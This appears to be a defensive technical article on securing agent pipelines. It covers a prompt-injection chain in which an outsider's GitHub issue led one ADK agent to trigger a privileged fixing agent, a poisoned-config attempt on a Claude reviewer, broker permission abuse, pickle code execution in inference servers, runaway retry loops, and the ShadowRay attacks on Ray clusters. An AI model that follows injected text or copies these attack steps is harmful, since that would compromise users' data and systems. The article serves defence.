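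The same article reports that in late February an autonomous program called HackerBot-Claw probed live GitHub workflows at Microsoft, Datadog and others. It tried to steer a Claude-based reviewer with a poisoned configuration file, but Claude noticed and refused. The talk abstract *One Agent to Rule Them All* describes a similar risk in the protocols agents use to communicate. It explains that an agent that delegates work may copy an outside agent's self-description into its own instructions, and that a malicious agent can use this to hijack the system.

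Pillar's claim is accurate if it means the first published case in which a public-facing agent's output could start a privileged agent in a major company's working repository. The word "exploitation" suggests more than that, because although the system was in production, Pillar staged the first attack in a copy and hasn't said where it staged the second. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case as an incident whose harm was "demonstrated". Anyone using such entries to count attacks would include a researcher's demonstration.

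### What the gate should have checked

The gate on issue-fix checked the role of the account that posted the command. From the second step of the attack onward, that account was not the author of the request.

| Step | Account that GitHub recorded | Author of the request |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider opens an issue | The outsider | The outsider |
| The analysis agent posts the command | adk-bot, a collaborator | The outsider |
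| The fixing agent starts work | adk-bot, a collaborator | The outsider |

The rule for a single agent, that it should use only the rights it shares with the sender, extends to a chain:

usable rights = R(author) ∩ R(first agent) ∩ R(second agent)

If a request carries only the rights shared by its originator and every agent that handles it, passing it through more agents can never add rights. In adk-python, the request instead took on the rights of the last account to handle it. If only shared rights had counted, a command from an outsider's issue would have failed whichever account posted it, because outsiders have no right to start the fixing agent. When an agent has read text from several people, it is safest to treat its output as coming from the least trusted of them.

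Pillar recommends separate accounts for each agent and narrower tokens. Separate accounts would have broken this chain, provided that the triage agent's account was not a collaborator, but they don't help if someone later adds that account to the list of approved callers for convenience. Signatures have a similar limit. In the refund example that Help Net Security describes, each agent signs its own database changes, and Google recommends a separate service account for each agent in real deployments. A signature on adk-bot's comment would have correctly proved that the triage agent wrote it, but not that the comment was safe to act on.

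Even a command from a real maintainer doesn't make the rest of the issue safe, as Guan's attack on Copilot showed. The system therefore has to keep track of where each piece of text the agent reads came from, as well as where the command that starts it came from. For the command, Pillar advises requiring a signal that untrusted text can't produce, such as a maintainer's approval given outside the comment thread. The gate in adk-python checked only the name of the last account to pass the request on, when it should have traced the request back to the person who wrote it.

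## What goes wrong in the queues and topics that carry agent tasks?

In adk-python, one agent started another through a public comment. Inside a company, agents more often pass work to each other through a message broker, which has a similar weakness. The broker checks whether an account may send to a queue, but not who first wrote the request. An attacker who gains permission to send can give the agent work directly, bypassing the webhook's signature check.

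### Who can send, read and redirect messages

With the right permission, an attacker can plant tasks, read other people's data or divert work away from the agent. The table lists the permission each attack requires in six common services. In Kafka, a *consumer group* is a set of programs that share the work of reading a topic. In RabbitMQ, senders publish to an *exchange*, which passes messages to the queues connected to it.

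| Service | Plant a task | Read messages | Divert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SQS (queues) | Send to the queue | Receive from the queue | Delete messages, or change the queue's settings |
| Amazon SNS (topics) | Publish to the topic | Subscribe to the topic | Change a subscription's filter so that the agent misses some messages |
| Google Pub/Sub | Publish to the topic | Attach a new subscription | Change the address to which a subscription delivers |
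| Kafka | Write to the topic | Read the topic through any consumer group | Read through the agents' own consumer group |
| RabbitMQ | Write to the exchange | Read from the queue | Delete the queue, or disconnect it from the exchange |
| Redis | Run commands that add to a list | Run commands that read the list | Run commands that remove entries |

A planted message does more harm to an agent than to an ordinary program, because the agent may follow instructions in the text. Its developers may even have told it to trust any message on the company's own queue.

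Unauthorized copying of messages is easiest to miss with a topic, because the agent still gets its own copy of every message. Google Cloud describes this as a governance gap that lets an unapproved service subscribe to sensitive events without anyone noticing. Taking messages from a queue is easier to notice, because suppliers start to complain that nobody has answered them.

Read permission on a queue or topic can let a program do more than read messages. According to Apache Kafka's *Authorization and ACLs*, a program needs only Read permission on the topic and the group to join a consumer group and record which messages the group has finished. A reporting tool with Read permission on the agents' topic and group could therefore mark unprocessed invoices as finished, and the agents would skip them. Giving the tool its own group instead prevents this. In RabbitMQ, a program with read permission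 can empty the whole queue.

An attacker can also reach the queue through the agent's own role. When an SQS queue triggers a Lambda function, the function's execution role needs permission to receive and delete messages from it. An attacker who steals the role's credentials can use them to read other suppliers' invoices and delete them before the agent sees them. The role doesn't need permission to send to the same queue. If it has that permission anyway, a hijacked agent can leave tasks for its own later runs.

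### Brokers that trust whoever connects

Redis, an in-memory database that many developers also use as a broker, is designed, like Ray, for settings where only trusted programs can connect. Since version 3.2.0, a server with default settings and no password accepts commands only from programs on its own machine, but an administrator can switch this protection off. SecurityWeek reports that the official Redis container doesn't require a password by default, because its makers expect people to run it on an internal network. Since version 6, Redis can give each program a named account with only the commands it needs. Programs in many installations still share one password, which may let the webhook code delete the entire database when it only needs to add messages.

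Kafka can restrict each program to particular topics, but only after an administrator turns on the component that enforces the rules. Until then, any logged-in client can do anything, says Conduktor, which sells Kafka tools, in its guide *Kafka ACLs*. With enforcement on, only administrators can use a topic that has no rules, unless someone has turned on the setting that opens such topics to everyone.

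RabbitMQ's *Authentication, Authorisation, Access Control* explains that a new server creates an account named guest with the password guest, and refuses remote connections from that account. One line of configuration removes the restriction. Amazon's hosted version avoids the problem by deleting the account, according to AWS's *Simple authentication and authorization*.

Good settings also help only if the broker enforces them correctly. In April 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-33557* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, described a critical flaw in Kafka. Some brokers let clients log in with a signed token that names the user, and Kafka's default code accepted any token without checking the signature. The first fix was incomplete, and on 28 October Apache Kafka's *CVE List* announced that brokers using this login method still skipped the check if nobody had configured the address of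 the signing keys. An outsider who can reach such a broker can write a token naming any user, including an administrator. Versions 4.2.2, 4.3.1 and 4.4.0 will not start in this state, and administrators of older versions can set the address themselves.

Another flaw on the same list affects brokers that do enforce permissions. The broker processed requested changes to its settings before checking whether the client was allowed to make them, so a client with a login but no permissions could request a change and get back the contents of a file on the broker's machine in the error message. Kafka's developers fixed this in versions 4.2.2, 4.3.2 and 4.4.0.

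### How many brokers are open to the internet?

Security companies scan the internet for brokers that accept connections from anyone. The table combines a Redis count from Censys (2022), a later one from Wiz's *RediShell*, and counts of three other messaging systems from Censys' *Unauthenticated Message Queues are a Problem*. MQTT mostly connects sensors and other devices, NATS connects services in cloud systems, and ZeroMQ is a library that programs use to exchange messages without a broker.

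| System | Date | Reachable from the internet | Open without authentication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | September 2022 | 350,675 services | 39,405 | Censys |
| Redis | October 2025 | About 330,000 | About 60,000 | Wiz |
| MQTT | January 2026 | Over 650,000 hosts | Over 480,000 | Censys |
| NATS | January 2026 | 48,809 hosts | 3,979 | Censys |
| ZeroMQ | January 2026 | 20,102 hosts | 9,491 that broadcast messages | Censys |

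The two Redis counts come from different scanners, so they don't prove that the number of unprotected servers rose. The MQTT figures are also rough, since Censys reports 407,000 hosts worldwide that let strangers subscribe, but 429,084 in South Korea alone. Censys tested only whether strangers could read messages, and notes that a server may restrict publishing more tightly. None of these counts measures how many brokers carry tasks for agents.

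Messages in these queues and topics can still be sensitive. In a small sample of NATS traffic, Censys saw what looked like passwords and authentication tokens. In August 2025, Cybernews researchers found an unprotected Kafka broker belonging to the developer of two AI companion apps. teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images* reports that the broker streamed users' private conversations in real time, and Fox News reported a total of more than 43 million messages. Malwarebytes' *Video call app Huddle01 exposed 600K+ user logs* (2025) describes a similar leak at a video call company.

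An open broker may also let an attacker take over its machine. RediShell, a flaw that had been in Redis for about 13 years, allowed a client to submit a script that broke out of Redis's script sandbox and ran code on the host. The attacker had to log in first, unless the server had no password. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Redis Vulnerability (CVSS 10.0) Enables Remote Code Execution* (2025), Redis fixed the flaw on 3 October 2025 in five release lines, from version 6.2.20 in the oldest to 8.2.2 in the newest, and nobody had yet seen an attack. Shadowserver's *Open Redis Report*, which warns network owners about servers without authentication, tells them to assume that someone has already broken in.

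Attackers exploited a flaw of this type in ActiveMQ, a widely used Java broker. SC Media's *Over 6,400 Apache ActiveMQ servers at risk of ongoing attacks* reports that a researcher at Horizon3 found the flaw with Claude's help. VPN Central's *6,000+ Apache ActiveMQ instances vulnerable to CVE-2026-34197 remain exposed online* counts 6,364 exposed addresses on 19 April 2026. Versions 5.19.4 and 6.2.3 contain the fix. On versions 6.0.0 to 6.1.1, an older flaw lets attackers skip the login.

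### Messages that run code before the agent starts

A program has to turn its data into bytes before sending it (serialisation), and the consumer has to rebuild the data from those bytes (deserialisation). JSON can hold only simple data such as text, numbers and lists. Python's pickle format can hold almost any Python object because it records the steps for rebuilding the object, which may include calling a function.

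Whoever writes a pickled message can choose a function that runs when the message is unpickled. If a consumer unpickles a message from an attacker, the attacker's code runs with the consumer's permissions before the program looks at the content. Prompt filters, limits on the agent's tools and refusals by the model all come too late to prevent this.

Celery, a Python system for distributing background tasks, often uses Redis or RabbitMQ as its broker. Since version 4.0, released in 2016, it has accepted only JSON by default, but a developer can turn pickle back on, for instance to pass complicated objects between programs without converting them. Anyone who can write to the broker can then run code on every worker. Going back to JSON stops attackers from running code through pickle, but they can still plant tasks, because a JSON message names a task and its arguments, and a worker runs any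 task registered under that name.

Inference servers, which run language models and return their answers, had the same weakness. Large models need several processes or machines, and many servers connect these with ZeroMQ. *ShadowMQ* describes how Oligo Security found in 2024 that Meta's Llama Stack accepted ZeroMQ messages without authentication and unpickled them. ZeroMQ's Python library has a single function that receives and unpickles a message. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other projects, because their developers had copied from each other. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it came from vLLM.

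| Project | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a new, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added an HMAC check to messages |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | Not fully fixed by November 2025 | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Not fixed by November 2025 | None; the project is a research framework |

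Replacing pickle is the most thorough of these repairs. An HMAC check, like a webhook signature, blocks messages from anyone without the key, but if the server still unpickles messages that pass, someone who steals the key can run code. Switching vLLM back to its old engine restores the flaw.

It is hard to tell how many servers an outsider could have attacked. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, and the risk depends largely on whether outsiders can reach the socket (the connection point where a program listens). Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some clearly on production inference servers, but doesn't say how many used the vulnerable code. Nearly half the ZeroMQ hosts that Censys counted had sockets that only broadcast, so outsiders can listen to those sockets but can't send them malicious tasks.

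An attacker who runs code on the inference server can read every prompt and rewrite every answer, including the tool calls. The damage could go well beyond that server, because agents would carry out the attacker's choices even if the model resisted every prompt injection.

### When the same task arrives twice

Brokers repeat deliveries because they cannot distinguish a slow consumer from one that has crashed. The consumer takes a message, does the work and then confirms the message. If it crashes just before confirming, the broker delivers the message again, even though the work is finished. The broker also redelivers the message if the consumer takes longer than the broker allows.

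An agent can easily run for longer than the queue waits for confirmation. In the May 2022 thread *Cloud Run w/ pub/sub integration never stops running*, a developer's Pub/Sub subscription was set to wait 10 seconds for confirmation and then retry immediately. The average conversation that Sreenivasa measured lasted 33 seconds. With those settings, an agent that took that long and confirmed only at the end could receive the same task at 0, 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and have four runs working on it at once. The company should set the waiting time above the longest normal run, or have the agent's software keep extending it.

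Repeating a calculation wastes a little computer time and overwrites the first result, but repeating a payment sends the money twice. The model may also decide differently the second time, so the agent might pay an invoice on the first run and write to the supplier on the second to say that the company can't pay.

Payment services offer *idempotency keys* to prevent double payments. The caller sends a unique key with the request, and the service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

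An idempotency key stops a repeated agent run from paying an invoice twice only if both runs produce the same key. The model shouldn't generate the key, because it may generate a different one each time. The event's identifier is better, but if a supplier emails the same invoice twice, the two emails are separate events with different identifiers. Ordinary code should build the key from the supplier's number and the invoice number. Payment services also delete keys, sometimes after a day, while SQS can hold a message for up to 14 days, so the company still needs its own record of paid invoices.

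Email has no such keys. One remedy is to store the model's decision before carrying it out, so that a second run reuses it instead of asking the model again. A crash between sending the email and recording it can still cause a duplicate, but the supplier then receives the same email twice rather than two contradictory ones.

Some developers may prefer losing a task to repeating it. By default, Google's event service resends an unconfirmed message after progressively longer delays, according to Google Cloud's *Configure event-driven function retries*. Since 10 August 2026, developers have been able to choose a single attempt for functions on Google's Cloud Run service, according to Google Cloud's *Eventarc Release Notes*. A single attempt suits an agent that sends money, provided someone checks for tasks that never finished.

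Some messages fail on every attempt. A *dead-letter queue* collects messages that have failed a set number of times, so they stop blocking others. The limit matters more for an agent than for an ordinary program. If an agent emails a supplier and then crashes while updating a database on every attempt, a limit of five means the supplier gets five emails before the message goes to the dead-letter queue.

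A dead-letter queue needs the same protection as the main queue because it holds the same invoices. It may also contain an attacker's text, if that text made the agent crash. Sending all the failed messages back to the main queue after fixing the crash gives the attack another chance, and so does assigning a second agent to investigate the failures.

### A loop that multiplies

Suppose the invoice agent can add follow-up tasks to its own queue, such as checking the order or the bank details. A mistake, or an instruction in a supplier's email, causes every run to add two more tasks. The original message starts 1 run, which leads to 2, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. By the fifth hop, the agent has run 63 times.

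Retries make this far worse. If the broker tries every message three times, and each run publishes its two tasks before it fails, each message leads to six new ones.

| Hop | Runs if every message succeeds at once | Messages if each has three failed tries | Runs if each has three failed tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 108 |
| 3 | 8 | 216 | 648 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,296 | 3,888 |
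| 5 | 32 | 7,776 | 23,328 |
| Total | 63 | 9,331 | 27,993 |

If each run publishes *b* messages and the broker tries each message *r* times, the number of messages up to hop *h* is

((*rb*)ʰ⁺¹ − 1) / (*rb* − 1)

and the number of runs is *r* times that.

Model prices vary widely. If a model charges, for example, $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes, a run that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs 15 cents. The 63 runs would then cost $9.45, and the 27,993 runs about $4,200. The same loop in an ordinary function that finishes within a second would cost well under a dollar.

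Lambda's default limit of 1,000 simultaneous runs allows about 120,000 half-minute runs an hour, so the 27,993 runs could finish in about 14 minutes if the broker retried without delay.

### What loop detection misses

Lambda has stopped some loops since July 2023, when AWS (2023) introduced a limit of 16 recursive calls. AWS (2026) extended this to all commercial regions on 31 August 2026. Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande explain in *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions* that each message carries a counter. When the function sends a message through an AWS software library, the library increases the count it passes on. Once the count exceeds the limit, Lambda refuses the next run.

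The protection is on by default and costs nothing, but AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes several gaps:

- It covers loops between Lambda functions and through SQS, SNS, S3 and custom buses on EventBridge, AWS's event-routing service. A loop that passes through another service, such as the database DynamoDB, goes undetected.
- The function must use a recent enough version of AWS's library.
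- The warning email can take up to 3.5 hours. A metric records each stopped run immediately, so the company should set an alarm on that.
- A developer can allow a function to call itself. Lambda then neither stops the loop nor records the metric.

A counter can also miss loops that pass through email. If the invoice agent writes to a supplier whose mailbox replies automatically, the reply starts a new run with a fresh counter, and the two programs can keep replying to each other.

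The counter also measures the length of a chain, not the total number of runs. AWS does not explain how it treats a branching loop, but a count inside a message can only cover the runs that led to that message. If every run publishes two tasks, a limit of 16 still permits 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 runs, which would cost about $9,800 at the example price. They could finish in just over half an hour, long before the email might arrive.

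Lambda's loop detection may not take effect when tries fail, because Lambda doesn't count retries as recursion. SQS delivers messages roughly in the order they arrive, so the loop would work through one hop at a time. By the end of the seventh hop, after more than eight hours, the agent would have run about a million times at a cost of some $151,000, and the recursion counter would be at about half its limit. The model provider's rate limits would probably take effect before then, or a spending cap if the company had set one.

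A false alarm can also delay real work. When Lambda takes several messages in one batch, it uses the highest loop count among them and rejects the whole batch if that count exceeds 16. Real invoices in the batch go back to the queue and may end up in the dead-letter queue with the message flagged as looping.

Other platforms use similar limits. Digibee's integration service allows at most 25 jumps per event, according to Fernandes in *Control of "Jumps" in Pipelines at Digibee*. In *Cloud Run Functions with Eventrac*, on Google's forum, ArnabBatabyal described a function that converted uploaded files and kept producing more files. Someone explained in a reply that Google may deliver an event more than once, and that a function can restart itself by saving its output in the bucket that triggers it. Writing to a separate bucket avoids the second problem.

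A company can close most of these gaps by keeping its own counter in a database, shared by every run that descends from the same original event. Ordinary code adds one to the counter before each call to the model and stops the run if the count exceeds a limit, such as 50. Branches and retries then count towards one total. The code has to pass the original event's identifier along with each new task, and the model must not be able to change it.

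### Why stopping the agent doesn't empty the queue

The quickest way to switch off a runaway or hijacked agent on Lambda is to set the number of runs allowed at once to zero. This blocks new runs, but a run already in progress can keep publishing tasks until it reaches Lambda's 900-second limit.

The messages also remain in the broker. SQS keeps them for four days by default, and the Pub/Sub subscription in the 2022 thread kept them for seven. If the company repairs the agent and turns it back on the next morning, the agent starts on the planted tasks where it left off. It is safer to stop the work in this order:

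1. Disable the trigger as well as the function. Otherwise the trigger may keep fetching messages that can't run, until they reach their retry limit and move to the dead-letter queue.
2. Cut off the accounts that publish to the queue. RabbitMQ may keep using an old permission check until the client reconnects, so the administrator should also close open connections.
3. Copy the waiting messages to a protected place for the investigation.
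4. Remove the planted tasks from the main queue, the dead-letter queue and any queues of other agents that received follow-up work.
5. Restart the agent with a low limit on simultaneous runs, and watch what it does.

Kafka needs a different method for the fourth step, because it keeps messages after consumers have read them. The administrator has to move the consumer group's recorded position past the planted tasks, or the agents will read them after the restart.

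Deleting the whole backlog is quick, but it also discards genuine invoices, and the suppliers who sent them may not write again until their payments are overdue. If each message records the original event that led to it, the company can delete only the tasks that came from the attacker's email. Without that record, someone has to read the backlog and judge each message by its text, which an attacker may have written to look like an ordinary invoice.

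## What can an attacker do with an exposed Ray cluster?

Companies may use Ray to spread agent runs across many machines when one machine can't handle them all. An attacker who can reach Ray's control interface can run their own programs without going through the agent. This gives them more control than write access to a message broker, which lets them plant a task but usually leaves the agent to decide what to do with it.

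### Submitting a job means running code

A Ray cluster has one *head node* and any number of *worker nodes*. According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, the head node runs the control processes, including the autoscaler, which can adjust the number of workers to match demand. The head node also serves the *dashboard*, a web page that shows the cluster's machines and jobs, and the *Jobs API*, which accepts new jobs. Both normally use port 8265.

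A job starts with a web request to the Jobs API. The request contains a terminal command, which Ray runs on the head node by default. The command usually starts a Python script that divides its work into *tasks*, and Ray's scheduler sends the tasks to the workers. If the invoice company used Ray, its webhook code might submit a job for each email, or pass the emails to a long-running job that starts an agent task for each.

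An attacker who can submit a job therefore doesn't need to find a bug. Ray's *Security* guide for developers and operators lists other ways in. Ray Client, which lets developers use a cluster interactively from their own computers, gives the same access. Ray's components also exchange Python objects in a format related to pickle, so malicious messages pose the same danger.

The guide's central rule is that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." Whoever provides the machines has to keep outsiders off the network, and developers have to submit only code they trust. Ray doesn't isolate the jobs in a cluster from each other or give developers different permissions, so work that needs isolation needs its own cluster.

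### How attackers took over clusters

In March 2024, Oligo Security disclosed ShadowRay, a campaign against Ray clusters exposed to the internet. Attackers had submitted jobs that mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials. They could do this because Ray's Jobs API runs commands without authenticating the sender (CVE-2023-48022).

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a second campaign, by a different group, that Oligo found in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers, who used the name IronErn440, worked roughly as follows:

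1. They sent a small job to addresses across the internet. It told the receiving machine to contact a public testing service that records every contact, so each vulnerable cluster reported itself.
2. They submitted a script to each cluster that had responded. When a script failed, Ray's job history showed them the error message, and they corrected the script.
3. The script asked Ray for a list of the working machines and scheduled a task on each one, using an option that ties a task to a chosen machine.
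4. Each task downloaded more code, which installed a cryptocurrency miner and a timer that fetched the latest version every 15 minutes.
5. The attackers then used the captured clusters to look for more.

Spreading from one machine to the next is often the hard part of an intrusion, because the attacker may need another password or flaw for each machine. Here the attacker spread using a feature of Ray's scheduler that ordinary programs also use.

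Lumelsky and Elbaz call the result a self-propagating worm. The scanning fits that description, but in their account vulnerable machines reported back to the attackers, who then sent the full code. Oligo believes that the attackers had automated this, partly because they recovered so quickly after takedowns. Its evidence that a language model wrote much of the code is also indirect. The scripts contained long explanatory comments and pointless messages, including a comment that reads like an answer to a request.

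### What the attackers took

The attackers made the miners hard to notice. The miners used about 60% of a cluster's processors and ran under names that resembled parts of Linux. On machines with Nvidia A100 graphics processors, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent, Ray's dashboard showed no use of the graphics processor while a program held 23.9 GB of its memory. Operators who watch only Ray's dashboard could miss this, so they need to monitor the machines too. The scripts also killed rival miners and blocked their servers, since several criminal groups were competing for the same clusters.

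One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost between $3 million and $4 million a year to rent. That is at most about 46 cents per machine per hour, so most of the machines probably didn't have expensive graphics processors.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers stole the password to a company's production MySQL database, which gave them full control of it, and that compromised machines also held cloud credentials and other tokens. One server gave access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and data. The report shows that the attackers could have taken this archive and the proprietary models on other machines, but not that they did.

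Any company that runs agents on an exposed Ray cluster faces the same risk. The attackers could see users' requests and the code of running applications, so on the invoice company's cluster they could have read suppliers' emails and copied the agents' credentials.

### How the campaign survived takedowns

The attackers stored and updated their scripts on GitLab, a site where developers share code. GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025 after a report from Oligo. By 10 November they had a new repository on GitHub, which GitHub blocked on 17 November. They opened another account within two hours, and the campaign was still active when Oligo published its findings on 18 November.

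Removing the scripts interrupts updates but leaves the clusters open and doesn't remove the attackers' other ways back in. They had opened remote command lines to their own servers, one of which stayed connected for 22 hours, and added their own login keys to some machines. A company that only closes port 8265 may therefore still have an intruder. It should rebuild the machines and replace every credential that was on them.

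Limits on outgoing connections would have hindered several steps, including the first, when the machine had to contact the testing service. But many companies allow connections to GitHub and GitLab because their developers need them.

### Are 200,000 Ray servers really exposed?

Lumelsky and Elbaz give two totals for Ray servers exposed to the internet, "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000". Their charts come from Shodan, a search engine for devices and services that answer on the internet. The totals are hard to reconcile with their statement that the number had grown tenfold from "a few thousand", because a tenfold increase to 230,000 would mean that about 23,000 were exposed at the start.

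The report also notes that some of the servers are *honeypots*, decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers, but it doesn't estimate how many. Honeypots can inflate a count considerably, because one operator can run many of them and some imitate many products at once. Oligo confirmed that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already captured, but didn't give a number either.

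The Ray total also seems doubtful because it is more than two-thirds of Wiz's count for Redis, and Ray is a specialist tool while Redis is one of the world's most common databases. This is only a plausibility check, because Wiz and Shodan count in different ways.

Shodan's total is best treated as an upper limit on the number of exposed dashboards, and the number of real, open clusters may be far lower. The total also doesn't measure how many machines are at risk, since one dashboard can control a thousand of them. The evidence that attackers captured large, valuable clusters is much stronger than the evidence for any total.

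### A web page that could reach a private cluster

The clusters in both campaigns were open to the internet. CVE-2025-62593 is a separate flaw that let an attacker use a developer's web browser to reach Ray on the developer's computer, even if nobody outside could connect to Ray directly.

Ray's developers had foreseen that a web page might try to send commands to Ray on the same computer. Browsers identify themselves in the User-Agent header, which usually starts with "Mozilla", so Ray rejected requests whose header started that way. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), written for Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, explains that this check failed in Firefox and Safari. Both browsers follow web standards, which let a page's script change the header. Chrome doesn't let scripts change it, so the attack didn't work there.

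An attacker also had to get past the *same-origin policy*, the browser rule that normally stops a page from one site from freely exchanging data with another. They did this with *DNS rebinding*. The developer opens a page on the attacker's site, and the attacker then changes the site's DNS entry to point to the developer's own computer. Because the site's name is unchanged, the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site, and the page can submit a job that Ray runs on the developer's machine. A malicious advertisement on an ordinary site could have done the same.

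SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reports that the flaw has a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and that attackers could also use it against Ray on other machines near the developer's. Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the header test with proper checks on where a browser's request comes from.

On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave civilian federal agencies until 20 August to deal with it. The listing is good evidence that somebody used the flaw against unpatched systems, but not of how many. Saglam calls the listing accurate and says that upgrading is all that is needed to fix this flaw.

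An attacker could also use the browser route against an agent that controls Firefox on a machine running an old version of Ray. Opening one malicious page could be enough, because the page's script carries out the attack and the model wouldn't have to follow any instructions on the page.

### A flaw or a design?

Ray's maintainers accepted CVE-2025-62593 as a flaw because Ray was supposed to reject requests from web pages and didn't. They dispute CVE-2023-48022, arguing that Ray is meant to run submitted code, that the Jobs API is safe on the trusted network they designed it for, and that operators who expose it to the internet have ignored the instructions.

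Researchers object less to Ray running code than to its failure to check who sent it. Lumelsky and Elbaz argue that the "disputed" label causes practical problems. No release fixes the reported flaw, so upgrading does not help, and some companies may not realise that their version is exposed. They also concede part of the maintainers' case, writing that the attackers used Ray's features as designed and calling the problem "a configuration vulnerability at scale".

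Other organisations have mostly treated it as a vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database lists it, and Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) announced a web application firewall rule to block attempts to exploit it. The rule mainly helps operators who have opened a cluster to the internet against Ray's instructions. Google Cloud, in advice on running Ray that predates version 2.52, described the risk in much the same terms as the maintainers but also recommended ways to harden the cluster.

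Two other agent tools offer a useful comparison:

- PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents, came with an older server whose authentication was off by default. Its maintainers published an advisory and a fix. According to The Hacker News' *PraisonAI CVE-2026-44338 Auth Bypass Targeted Within Hours of Disclosure* (2026), a scanner was looking for the flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory appeared.
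- Ruflo, which coordinates groups of coding agents, let anyone who could reach one port use 233 tools, including one that ran commands. The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026) reports that the maintainer fixed it within 24 hours of the report and made the port answer only on its own machine.

Both maintainers accepted that a missing login was their own fault, which supports the researchers. But Ruflo's default configuration opened the port on every network interface, whereas Ray's dashboard is reachable only from its own machine unless someone changes a setting. Someone other than the person running the cluster may have changed it. Saglam advises users to look for this setting in container images and in Helm charts, which are packages for installing software on Kubernetes.

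The dispute continued after Ray added its own login in version 2.52.0, because the login was off by default. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, filed this default as CVE-2025-34351, with a severity of 9.3, and credited the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh. According to the filing, the vendor planned to turn authentication on in a later release. The CVE entry has since been rejected, so a search for known vulnerabilities by version won't find this default.

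I put more weight on what Ray's makers did next than on the label. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) wrote that relying on the network was enough for trusted environments but "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". Anyscale has since been moving towards a required login, which is much of what the researchers wanted.

### From an optional login to a default

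The login is a *token*, a secret string that every machine and program in the cluster must send with its requests. An outsider without the token can't submit a job, so requiring one would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns at the first step. It also stops the browser attack, because the malicious page can't read or guess the token.

Saglam's announcement said that the token would at first be "opt-out", but version 2.52.0 left it off. Ray's guide to token authentication and its edition for version 2.61 describe how the default changes:

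| Release | A script starts its own local cluster | An operator starts a head node by command |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No token available | No token available |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Off unless turned on | Off unless turned on |
| 2.59 | On, and Ray creates the token | On if the machine already has a token; otherwise the cluster starts without one and logs a warning |
| 2.61 (planned) | On, and Ray creates the token | On, and the head node won't start without a token |

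The latest Ray release in late October 2026 was 2.59.0, released on 2 October, according to pepy.tech's *ray* download statistics page. An operator who starts a head node with that release on a new machine still gets an open cluster and a line in the log. Multi-machine clusters don't get the token by default until version 2.61.

In version 2.59, a head node that finds a token turns authentication on, but a worker ignores the token unless the operator changes a setting, so the worker can't join the cluster. An operator in a hurry might get around this by turning authentication off on the head node.

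Old versions will remain in use for some time. Just over half of the downloads in the previous quarter were of eight releases between 2.53 and 2.58, which all have the browser fix but leave the token off. pepy.tech groups the remaining releases together, so the share of those downloads with the fix is unknown. Automated tests also download Ray repeatedly, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of running clusters.

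Some platforms added their own protections before the new defaults arrived. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI, for example, applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster that customers create.

### What one shared token leaves open

All users of a Ray cluster share one token, which gives them all the same rights. In the invoice company, the webhook code only needs to start one kind of agent, but its token also lets it run any command on any machine. An attacker who steals the token from the webhook code can do the same. The company can instead keep the token in a small program in front of Ray that accepts only requests to start the invoice agent with a given email.

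The token doesn't expire, and a cluster keeps the same one until someone restarts it. By default, Ray stores the token as plain text in a file and sends it unencrypted. Ray's guide therefore warns against exposing a cluster directly to the internet without encryption, even with token authentication on.

Ray's developers also have to add the token check by hand to each new HTTP service, according to Ray's design document *Token Authentication*. If they forget, that service accepts requests without a token, while the cluster's owner believes the token protects everything.

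The table compares the token with a closed network, for several positions an attacker might hold.

| Attacker's position | Closed network | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the internet | Stops the attack | Stops the attack |
| Web page in a developer's browser, with Ray older than 2.52.0 | Doesn't stop it | No token available |
| Program on another machine inside the network | Doesn't stop it | Stops it, unless the program can find the token |
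| Agent in the cluster that can only fetch web addresses | Doesn't stop it | Stops it, unless the fetching tool adds the token |
| Agent in the cluster that can run code | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

### When the agent is a Ray task

The last row matters most for event-triggered agents. Even if the invoice company has closed its network, turned on the token and installed the latest release, a supplier's email still reaches the agent, because handling those emails is its job. If the agent can run Python code inside its Ray task and an attacker takes control of it through the email, the attacker's code is already in the cluster. That code can usually read the token, because programs running under the same account on a machine share one token file. It can then schedule a task on every machine, as IronErn440 did.

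The code can also use whatever permissions the machine has. Some of the captured machines in the 2025 campaign had access to AWS roles. In Ray, agents with different jobs may run on the same machine, so giving the invoice agent a narrow role achieves little if that agent can start a task on a machine the payments agent uses.

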